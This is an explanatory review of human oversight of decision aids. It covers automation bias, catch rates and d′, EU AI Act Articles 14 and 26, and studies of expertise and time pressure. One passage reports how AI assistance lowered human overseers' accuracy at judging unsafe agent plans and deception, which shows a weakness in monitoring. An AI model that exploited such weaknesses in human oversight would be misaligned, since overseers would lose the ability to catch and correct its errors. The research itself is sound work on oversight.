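# Human oversight of automated decision support: do training, time and review procedures help people catch errors?

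## What does it mean to oversee a decision aid, and what counts as catching an error?

In human oversight of automated decision support, software recommends a judgement and a person checks it before it takes effect. The software, or decision aid, can be anything from a rule-based expert system to a language model. The person, or reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Hospitals, banks, benefit offices and employers work this way, and they rely on the reviewer to stop wrong recommendations.

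*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that reads CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do. Suppose the tool gives a low probability to a scan that shows a thin bleed. To correct the error, the doctor has to do three things. She has to notice a sign that something is wrong, such as a pale strip that doesn't fit the low score. She has to judge that the tool is wrong and that the strip is blood, not an artefact of the scanner. Then she has to act, by recording a bleed and calling a surgeon.

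She can fail at any of these. If she reads the score and signs off without opening the images, she never notices. If she sees the strip but dismisses it, her judgement fails. Or she may be fairly sure of the bleed but sign off anyway because she doesn't want to contradict the hospital's new software. The patient's chart looks the same in every case, but the remedies probably differ. More time per scan might help a doctor who never opened the images, but it would do little for one who is afraid to overrule the tool.

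A reviewer catches an error when she recognises that the aid is wrong. Her catch rate is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that she identifies as wrong. She can catch an error without acting on it or finding the right answer. A doctor, for example, can rightly reject one diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. An experimenter who records only the final decision cannot tell whether a reviewer missed an error or caught it and did not act.

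Oversight is broader than this. Gaube and colleagues define it as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce an AI system's risks through monitoring and intervention. This includes the developer who watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance over many scans, and the compliance officer who can order the hospital to have it retrained. The doctor reading the scan does the real-time part, one case at a time.

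### Omission errors, commission errors and their causes

Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s divided reviewers' errors into two kinds. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an omission error as missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, either without verifying it or despite evidence against it. Verification means comparing the recommendation with evidence that does not come from the aid. For example, a doctor can verify a recommendation by opening the images, but not by rereading the tool's own explanation.

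Skitka found both errors in an experiment with 80 students, who did simplified flight tasks on a computer. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported positions on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average, those with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against about 84, because the monitor was right so often that its help outweighed the errors it induced. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an aid is wrong.

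Skitka counted any response to a silent event, even the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed it, so her omission figure measures only noticing. The commission figure is harder to interpret, because a student who pressed the wrong button may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and followed the monitor anyway. To distinguish these explanations, Skitka later ran scenario studies in which the automated and the other information were equally prominent.

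With many newer aids, errors of omission and commission overlap. The CT tool scores every scan, so a low score on a scan with a bleed is both a failure to flag the bleed and a recommendation to treat the scan as clear. One researcher might classify the missed bleed as an omission error and another as a commission error, but in both cases the doctor has not caught the tool's error.

Automation bias and complacency are two further terms for what lies behind such errors. Automation bias, a term that comes mostly from research on decision aids, is the tendency to follow an aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Complacency, a term that comes mostly from research on operators who monitor a system while doing other work, is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and Bias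 in Human Use of Automation* and argued that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator with too much to do shifts her attention from the automated task to the manual ones, while the user of a decision aid gives too little attention to evidence that would contradict it. On this account, a person can look at the right gauge and still not take in what it shows.

Complacency is the harder of the two to prove. If an aid fails once in ten thousand cases, a reviewer with other duties may be right to check only a sample, even though she will sometimes miss the failure. A missed error is therefore not enough to show complacency without some standard for how much checking the aid deserved. Asking people how much they trust the aid is not enough either. Skitka's students guessed that the monitor's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure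 of 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

### Catching more errors without being more discerning

A catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation will catch 100% of the errors. It should be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of the aid's correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from work on radar, uses the two rates to calculate sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer tells right advice from wrong, and the criterion, which is the reviewer's general readiness to reject advice.

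Imagine that every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong recommendations leave more of it on average, but the two spreads overlap, so that some wrong advice looks fine and some sound advice looks odd. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, marks how much suspicion it takes before she rejects. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width, the formulas are short:

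d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher c means a person is more reluctant to reject.

In the table, three invented reviewers assess 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. A "right call" means rejecting a wrong recommendation or accepting a correct one.

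| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 10) | Correct ones rejected (of 90) | Right calls (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 9 | 86 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Ben | 8 | 30 | 68 | 1.27 | −0.21 |
| Carla | 8 | 9 | 89 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Ben's catch rate is 80% and Anna's is 50%, but he is no better at telling wrong advice from right, since their d′ is the same apart from rounding. He catches more errors because he rejects more of everything, 38 recommendations to her 14, and some of the extra rejections are errors. Carla catches as many errors as Ben with no more false alarms than Anna, so she is better than both of them at telling wrong advice from right.

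Ben may still be doing a good job. He catches three more errors than Anna and makes 21 more needless rejections, so his approach is better than hers if a missed error does more than seven times the harm of a needless rejection. That may well be true of a bleed in the brain, but probably not of a misfiled invoice. An organisation can weigh these harms and tell staff to be stricter, but getting Anna to perform like Carla is a different and presumably harder task.

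The column of right calls can also be misleading. Someone who accepts all 100 recommendations unread makes 90 right calls, one more than Carla. When an aid is mostly right, people can score high on overall accuracy without checking its recommendations, so a study that reports only overall accuracy cannot show whether oversight works.

This distinction matters for every remedy that organisations try. They train reviewers, give them more time or add a second reviewer. Some use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by recording their own judgement first. Others use structured reflection, a fixed set of steps for re-examining a judgement, such as listing the evidence against it. Any of these could raise the catch rate by improving discrimination or only by making people readier to reject advice. If a trainer tells staff only that the software is often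 wrong, they may become like Ben, readier to reject its advice but no better at telling when it is wrong.

All these measures depend on someone knowing which ten recommendations were wrong, and in live work this is usually uncertain. Testers therefore place known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases. The samples also need to be large enough, because with only ten errors, one lucky catch raises the catch rate by ten percentage points.

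Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask what makes oversight effective. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The next is error detection. The most demanding is synergy, in which the reviewer intervenes on faulty outputs and leaves sound ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. Ben might pass as an error detector, but he is far from synergy because he adds mistakes of his own.

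### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Being able to spot errors doesn't help a reviewer whose objections have no effect. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee effectively.

Causal power means that the person overseeing a system can make a relevant difference to it or its effects. What this takes depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button, while a tool that scores university applications might only need a reviewer who can disregard the score and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that does not work or giving input that the workplace ignores by default.

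Epistemic access means that she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are open to her and what each would lead to. She does not need perfect knowledge. Self-control means that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Fitting intentions mean that she wants to avert the risk. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

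Epistemic access gives the doctor with the CT scan most of what is needed for noticing and judging, and causal power allows the doctor to act. All three steps also require self-control and the wish to get it right. The scheme helps identify why an arrangement fails. For example, a course can improve doctors' knowledge, but it will not help much if the real obstacle is that nobody may change the tool's entry without a consultant's signature.

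The conditions are less useful as a test. They come from conceptual analysis, not measurement, and the second is partly circular because it counts a reviewer's knowledge as sufficient when she knows enough to meet her objectives. A manager cannot confirm in advance from a training record that she knows enough, so someone has to check whether she catches the errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

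The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and medicine. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, according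 to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can do great harm.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in the context of hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, in *The EU AI Act*). Among the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, authority corresponds to causal power, and competence and training correspond to epistemic access. Support might include a tolerable workload, though the quoted wording does not specify this.

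Neither article sets a catch rate or any other measure of results. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias, and procedures for testing compliance will be complex. Awareness is also an odd target, since Skitka's students knew that their monitor made mistakes.

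These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the new dates for both providers and deployers are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready.

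The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it changes their scope in two ways. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A benefits office could therefore run an older high-risk system for nearly four more years before it has to meet the oversight duties. The Commission may also limit the application of Article 14 and some other provisions, but not Article 26, for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

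The Omnibus did rewrite Article 4, the duty of AI literacy, which covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally and has applied since February 2025. Article 4 previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Commission proposed to drop that obligation and shift the responsibility to itself and the member states, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) recounts, but Parliament and Council kept it in a weaker form. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. Recital 8 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller firms and feedback that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for competence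 and training for high-risk systems, but it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the only training duty the Act places on a reviewer's employer is the weaker one in Article 4.

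## How often do people catch a decision aid's errors?

Without special measures, people in experiments usually catch about a fifth to a half of a decision aid's errors. They would have got some of the same cases wrong on their own, so this range doesn't show how much damage the aid does. To measure that, researchers have to compare people's decisions when the aid is wrong with their decisions when they have no aid.

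Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare and estimated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, gives the full calculation, which used the only four of the review's 74 studies that were similar enough to pool. In three of them, people read electrocardiograms with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for drug infusions. People got 231 of 427 decisions (54%) wrong with the computer's wrong output and 172 of 407 (42%) wrong without it.

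The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 11% to 44%, and it probably understates the uncertainty. In the largest study, for instance, thirty physicians made all 360 decisions, and decisions by the same person aren't independent. The four studies date from 1995 to 2009, and two of them did not find a clear effect individually. The 26% is a relative increase. Wrong advice added about 12 percentage points to an error rate of 42%, so most of the wrong decisions would probably have happened without it.

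Some researchers isolate the aid's influence by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. In four such studies that Goddard reviewed, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The aids could still help overall, as in one of these studies, where 7% of cases went from right to wrong but the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. The switching figures cannot be converted into catch rates because they include cases in which the aid was right, and few of the healthcare studies stated how often it was right.

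### A wrong aid compared with no aid

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that was unsafe for them. For three patients, the alerts correctly warned of this drug. For another three, the alerts missed it and warned against a safe drug instead, so a student could make an omission error, a commission error or both. The remaining three patients had no alerts. The students knew that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and they had instructions to check every time against a drug reference built into the system.

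| Share of scenarios in which students... | No alerts | Working alerts | Failing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| caught the dangerous drug | 51% | 92% | 22% |
| withheld the safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Without alerts, the students caught only half of the dangerous drugs. With failing alerts, they caught less than a quarter, 29 percentage points fewer than with no alerts. They caught 70 points fewer with failing alerts than with working ones, but 41 of those points came from losing the help that working alerts gave. For the safe drug, working alerts hardly helped, so the false warning caused almost the whole rise in errors.

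The value of such a system depends on how often it fails. If students behaved in each condition as they did here, they would miss fewer dangerous drugs with alerts than without them, as long as the alerts worked in more than about 41% of scenarios. If withholding a safe drug counts as an equally bad mistake, the threshold rises to about two-thirds. These figures are rough because students would presumably trust the alerts less if they saw them fail that often.

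*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, reports a randomized simulation in which an AI system suggested a diagnosis in every consultation, but only some of the physicians saw it. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who did not. So perhaps 20 of the 29 matching errors would have occurred even if the suggestion had been hidden. A researcher without this comparison group might have attributed all 29 to automation bias. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from a slight reduction to a fivefold increase in the odds of a matching error.

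In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied help from language models on a much larger scale, collecting judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 items resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as checking facts or deciding whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's. One assistant, built on Sonnet, offered up to three possible answers with short rationales. The other, built on Gemini, divided the task into subtasks and suggested answers to many of them.

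Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the Sonnet assistant and 64.5% with the Gemini one. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it, and on items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. With help, people's answers became more like the model's, even when it was wrong. On one set of agents' plans, assisted committees recognised fewer of the unsafe plans and more of the safe ones, which seems to reflect, at least partly, a greater readiness to approve plans of either kind.

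As Shi and colleagues state, these comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that the assistants caused the fall. They also count an item as one the model got wrong based on the model's standalone answer, and the assistant might have shown people something else. More direct evidence comes from cases in which Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate on the list was right. Among people who chose from the list, only 11% picked the right candidate on a test of spotting deception and 16% on a test about values. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so people were not simply taking the top-ranked one. They may have found the same wrong answer appealing for the same reasons as the model did, or its rationale may have persuaded them.

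### Less checking, and checking that fails

The simulated prescribing system logged every time a student opened the drug reference. A follow-up by the same group, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), used these logs to test whether alerts had replaced the students' own checking.

In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it when there were no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts failed and 18.2% when they worked. The 18.2% is not worrying in itself, because a student who has just read a correct warning has less left to look for. Nothing warned students of the dangerous drug in either of the other two conditions, yet fewer looked it up when the alerts failed than when there were none. They seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the drug was safe.

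Students who made errors had spent less of their time checking the reference. Those who missed the dangerous drug had spent 24.7% of their time in it, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. Among students who saw a false warning, the figures were 23.6% for those who obeyed it and 29.7% for those who did not. The follow-up calls a causal link very likely. That is plausible, but nobody assigned students to check more or less, and students who know more about drugs might both read more carefully and recognise more errors because of what they already know.

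Students also made errors after opening the relevant page. About 35% of students without alerts, and 46% of those whose alerts failed, missed the dangerous drug despite opening the page that described the problem. Among students who opened the safe drug's page, which contradicted the warning, 46% still withheld the drug. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people can look at the right evidence without taking it in. A log of opened pages is therefore weak evidence that someone has verified a recommendation.

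Heavy workloads do not seem to explain these failures. In another analysis of the same experiment, students who missed dangerous drugs had a lower mental load than those who caught them. Interruptions and longer drug lists did not clearly change how often failing alerts misled people. Older studies in Goddard's review had more mixed results. In some, heavier workloads were linked to more reliance on an aid, but in one, harder trials improved performance, perhaps because people inspected the data more closely. Time limits are separate from workload, since a reviewer can be short of time on an easy task.

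### How much does expertise help?

Students may be easier to mislead than practising professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists of varying experience on 50 mammograms. The radiologists classified each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, which let them control which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

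When the aid's suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience therefore made a large difference only when the aid was wrong, so a hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would see little reason to prefer senior staff as reviewers.

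*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that the higher figures are for accuracy when the aid's advice was correct. Because they don't show accuracy without an aid, the 60-point fall among inexperienced readers probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. In the prescribing experiment, more than half of the equivalent fall came from losing correct help.

The figures don't exactly measure how often radiologists catch errors, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong category. A doctor can also classify an image correctly and still act on the AI's error. In a breast-imaging simulation from October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had classified an image correctly still followed the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases when they chose what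 to do for the patient.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study, did include readings without an aid. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers judged the scans with these false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced ones stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, the last result is weak evidence that experts are immune, and Dratsch's experts were not. But in both studies, more experienced readers were less affected by wrong advice. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also cites two studies in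 which experts were less likely to follow it.

People with the same job can differ greatly in how often they catch wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, an experiment from 2021, 28% of radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received, while almost the same share gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 17% rejected all of it and 42% went wrong every time. These all-or-nothing results are more common when each person sees few wrong recommendations, because a person is more likely to miss both of two errors than all of ten. Some of the physicians who never resisted wrong advice still had fairly high overall accuracy, so an employer could not have identified them from their general performance.

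Experts might do better because they can tell good advice from bad, or only because they are more reluctant to take any advice. A reader study from October 2026, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, offers some evidence. Clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI system's recommendation. When the two differed, professors accepted the recommendation in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. When professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents. This suggests professors were better than junior residents at judging which recommendations to reject, though they were still wrong in most of the cases where they did so. Senior residents, who rejected recommendations least often, were right in 14 of 30.

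The ear-disease system was very accurate, so clinicians who rejected its advice were often wrong. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing its output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's first answer matched the AI's, so disagreement with the AI on the main diagnosis cannot have caused the change.

### Which errors people let through

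The direction of an error also matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a pupil's exercise. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was labelled as a colleague's or an AI system's, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off in either version.

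On the harsh mark, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points when it was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 points when it was attributed to an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the colleague figure. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and regions, it is 0.30 points, or 22%. On the lenient mark, teachers were off by 1.94 points when it was attributed to a colleague and 1.82 when it was attributed to an AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

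Goulas and colleagues conclude that deference to AI depends on the direction of its errors. The teachers deferred more to the mark when it was labelled as the AI's, but only when it was too harsh. Under both labels, they stayed further from the fair mark when the 5 was too generous than when it was too harsh, perhaps because many teachers are unwilling to give a 2.

The experiment is a poor guide to how often reviewers notice errors in practice, because the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out and the outcome is an average distance, which cannot give a catch rate. It is better evidence of how reluctant people are to overrule a mark. The proposed explanation is also weakly supported. Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh marks mostly to a belief that the AI was competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions.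 Their mediation analysis cannot establish whether this belief caused the effect, because the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark.

The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Still, there is no sign that people who are comfortable with technology defer less, and Sánchez reports that physicians trained in AI literacy also followed a model's wrong advice.

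The evidence is mixed, but neither omission nor commission errors seem to be harder to catch in general. Goddard cites an aviation study in which people made 55% of the possible omission errors and no commission errors, whereas Skitka's students did worse with wrong instructions than with missing ones. The prescribing students missed the dangerous drug somewhat more often than they obeyed the false warning, but the difference was clear only in scenarios with an interruption. Whether people catch an error probably depends a lot on how visible the contrary evidence is and how the aid presents its output. In another study that Goddard reviewed, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen.

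Detection also depends on whether the aid's errors resemble human ones. Goddard describes a study of computer-aided detection in which readers easily dismissed the software's false alarms because they were generally unlike those people raised. In the primary care simulation, by contrast, physicians who never saw the AI's wrong suggestion often made the same mistake. Shi and colleagues found that human and model errors overlapped but also differed in many cases. Before seeing Sonnet's suggestions, committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so they had the ability to correct the model on those items. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

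### What people learn from the aid's record

People adjust their checking to some extent according to how reliable the aid has been. Goddard found several studies in which a highly but not perfectly reliable aid made people complacent, while a less reliable one kept them more alert. According to one 2007 study, performance suffers or people stop using the aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. In other studies, people monitored an aid better when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

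A more accurate aid can therefore be the better choice even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one aid is wrong in 1 case out of 100 and its reviewers catch a fifth of its errors, while another is wrong in 10 out of 100 and its reviewers catch half. The first lets 0.8 errors through per 100 cases, and the second lets 5 through. The more accurate aid becomes a problem if its rare errors are much more harmful, or if an organisation has promised that staff will catch nearly all of them.

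People do not always become warier when a decision aid makes many errors. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, presented two series of 21 cases in which 11 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, if a few missing answers count as rejections. That gives a d′ of about 0.97, so they could tell wrong advice from right to some degree, but not well. The first wrong recommendation came fifth in each series, and participants accepted it 28 times out of 68 (41%). Since they accepted half of the wrong recommendations overall, they do not appear to have become warier as the errors accumulated, although later cases may have been harder.

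Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians recruited online do better when they can see how their decisions turn out. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

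The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the supposedly sensitive group and 51 for the other. Their attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought the system was. In a second experiment the drug had no effect at all, and the physicians did not realise this.

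Following the AI's classification also limited what participants could learn. A participant who treated 89% of the 30 patients labelled sensitive to the drug left only about three untreated, too few for a useful comparison. In the other group, about 13 patients went untreated, and the average rating was nearly correct. The experiments had no condition without a classification, so it is uncertain how much of the misjudgement came from the AI's labels and how much from the general difficulty of judging a drug this way. Outside an experiment, results usually arrive later and are harder to interpret, and a physician who trusts a wrong classification may never treat enough patients differently to discover the error.

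## Does time pressure make people miss more errors?

Time pressure probably makes people miss more errors, although few experiments have measured this directly. With less time, people usually check less, and the experiments that report separate results for wrong advice mostly suggest that hurried people handle it worse. But overall accuracy falls in some experiments, hardly changes in others and rises in a few. Much of this inconsistency arises because people who follow a reliable aid without checking it are usually right.

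### How accuracy can hold up while the catch rate falls

Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and reviewers correct every error they catch. An unhurried reviewer keeps 88 of the 90 right answers and corrects six of the ten wrong ones. A hurried reviewer accepts nearly everything, so she keeps all 90 right answers but corrects only two wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Right answers kept (of 90) | Wrong answers corrected (of 10) | Correct overall (of 100) | Catch rate |
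|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 88 | 6 | 94 | 60% |
| Hurried | 90 | 2 | 92 | 20% |

Under the deadline, overall accuracy drops by 2 points and the catch rate by 40 points. The number of the aid's errors that get through doubles from four to eight, but the hurried reviewer also no longer changes two right answers to wrong ones, which offsets half of that loss. A manager who saw only the overall figures might therefore think that the deadline had done almost no harm.

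The effect of hurrying depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose it were right in 60 of 100 cases, and both reviewers kept the same proportion of its right answers and corrected the same proportion of its wrong ones as before. The unhurried reviewer would then get about 83 cases right and the hurried one 68. If the aid were right in about 95 of 100 cases, they would tie, and with an even better aid the hurried reviewer would get more right. Real reviewers would probably be warier of an aid that often failed, so the estimated gap at 60% may be too large, but the direction seems right.

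Hurrying can even raise overall accuracy with the original aid if unhurried people reject too much good advice. If the unhurried reviewer had kept only 82 of the 90 right answers, she would still have caught three times as many errors as her hurried colleague, but she would have got 88 cases right, four fewer than the colleague did.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with results similar to those in the table. The 316 participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The aid recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best choice earned half a point. Some participants saw no timer. Others saw one timer for the whole 20-minute session and another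 for each alien, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds.

Among people who saw the advice together with the puzzle, accuracy was 77% without timers and 74% with them. But they agreed with wrong or second-best advice 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them, a statistically significant increase. About 40% of the advice was wrong or second-best, so people with timers followed roughly seven more such recommendations in every 100 puzzles. Accuracy fell by less than that partly because second-best answers still earned half a point, and perhaps also because hurried people followed more of the good advice. Among people with no aid, accuracy fell from 66% without timers to 51% with them, so the aid seems to have offset much of the accuracy lost to hurrying.

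The 59% can't be converted directly into a catch rate, because half of the poor advice was only second-best, and a participant could have checked it and found it acceptable. Swaroop and colleagues' three measures (accuracy, response time and agreement with poor advice) also don't include how often people rejected good advice, so the timers may have made people worse at telling good advice from bad, or only more willing to accept any advice.

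An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 159 people, found no clear increase in agreement with poor advice (51% without timers, 56% with them). Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. People kept working fast after the timers were removed, so the comparison may understate the effect of time pressure. The same may be true of several experiments below, which also tested the same people with more and with less time.

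In the larger experiment, people who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without timers. The half of participants who followed less poor advice were more accurate than both the aid alone and people without an aid, even under time pressure. This is partly because Swaroop and colleagues grouped participants by how often they followed poor advice, which itself lowers accuracy. But the pattern mostly held when they grouped people by their behavior in the first half of the session and measured accuracy in the second.

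### Searching images against the clock

Many of the other experiments use visual search, often a simulation of airport luggage screening. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe a study in which Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of bags. People worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, people with the aid saw its advice before inspecting the bag, and the shorter limit reduced performance with and without the aid. In the other, they saw the advice afterward, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for people who worked alone. The shorter limit did not improve performance in either experiment. People with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

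Later papers cite this study for different conclusions. Salatino and colleagues mention it as a case in which people agreed with many incorrect recommendations. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that people rely less on a system when time is short. Both could be true, but neither paper reports how much wrong advice people accepted in 4.5 seconds and how much in 9, which would settle the matter.

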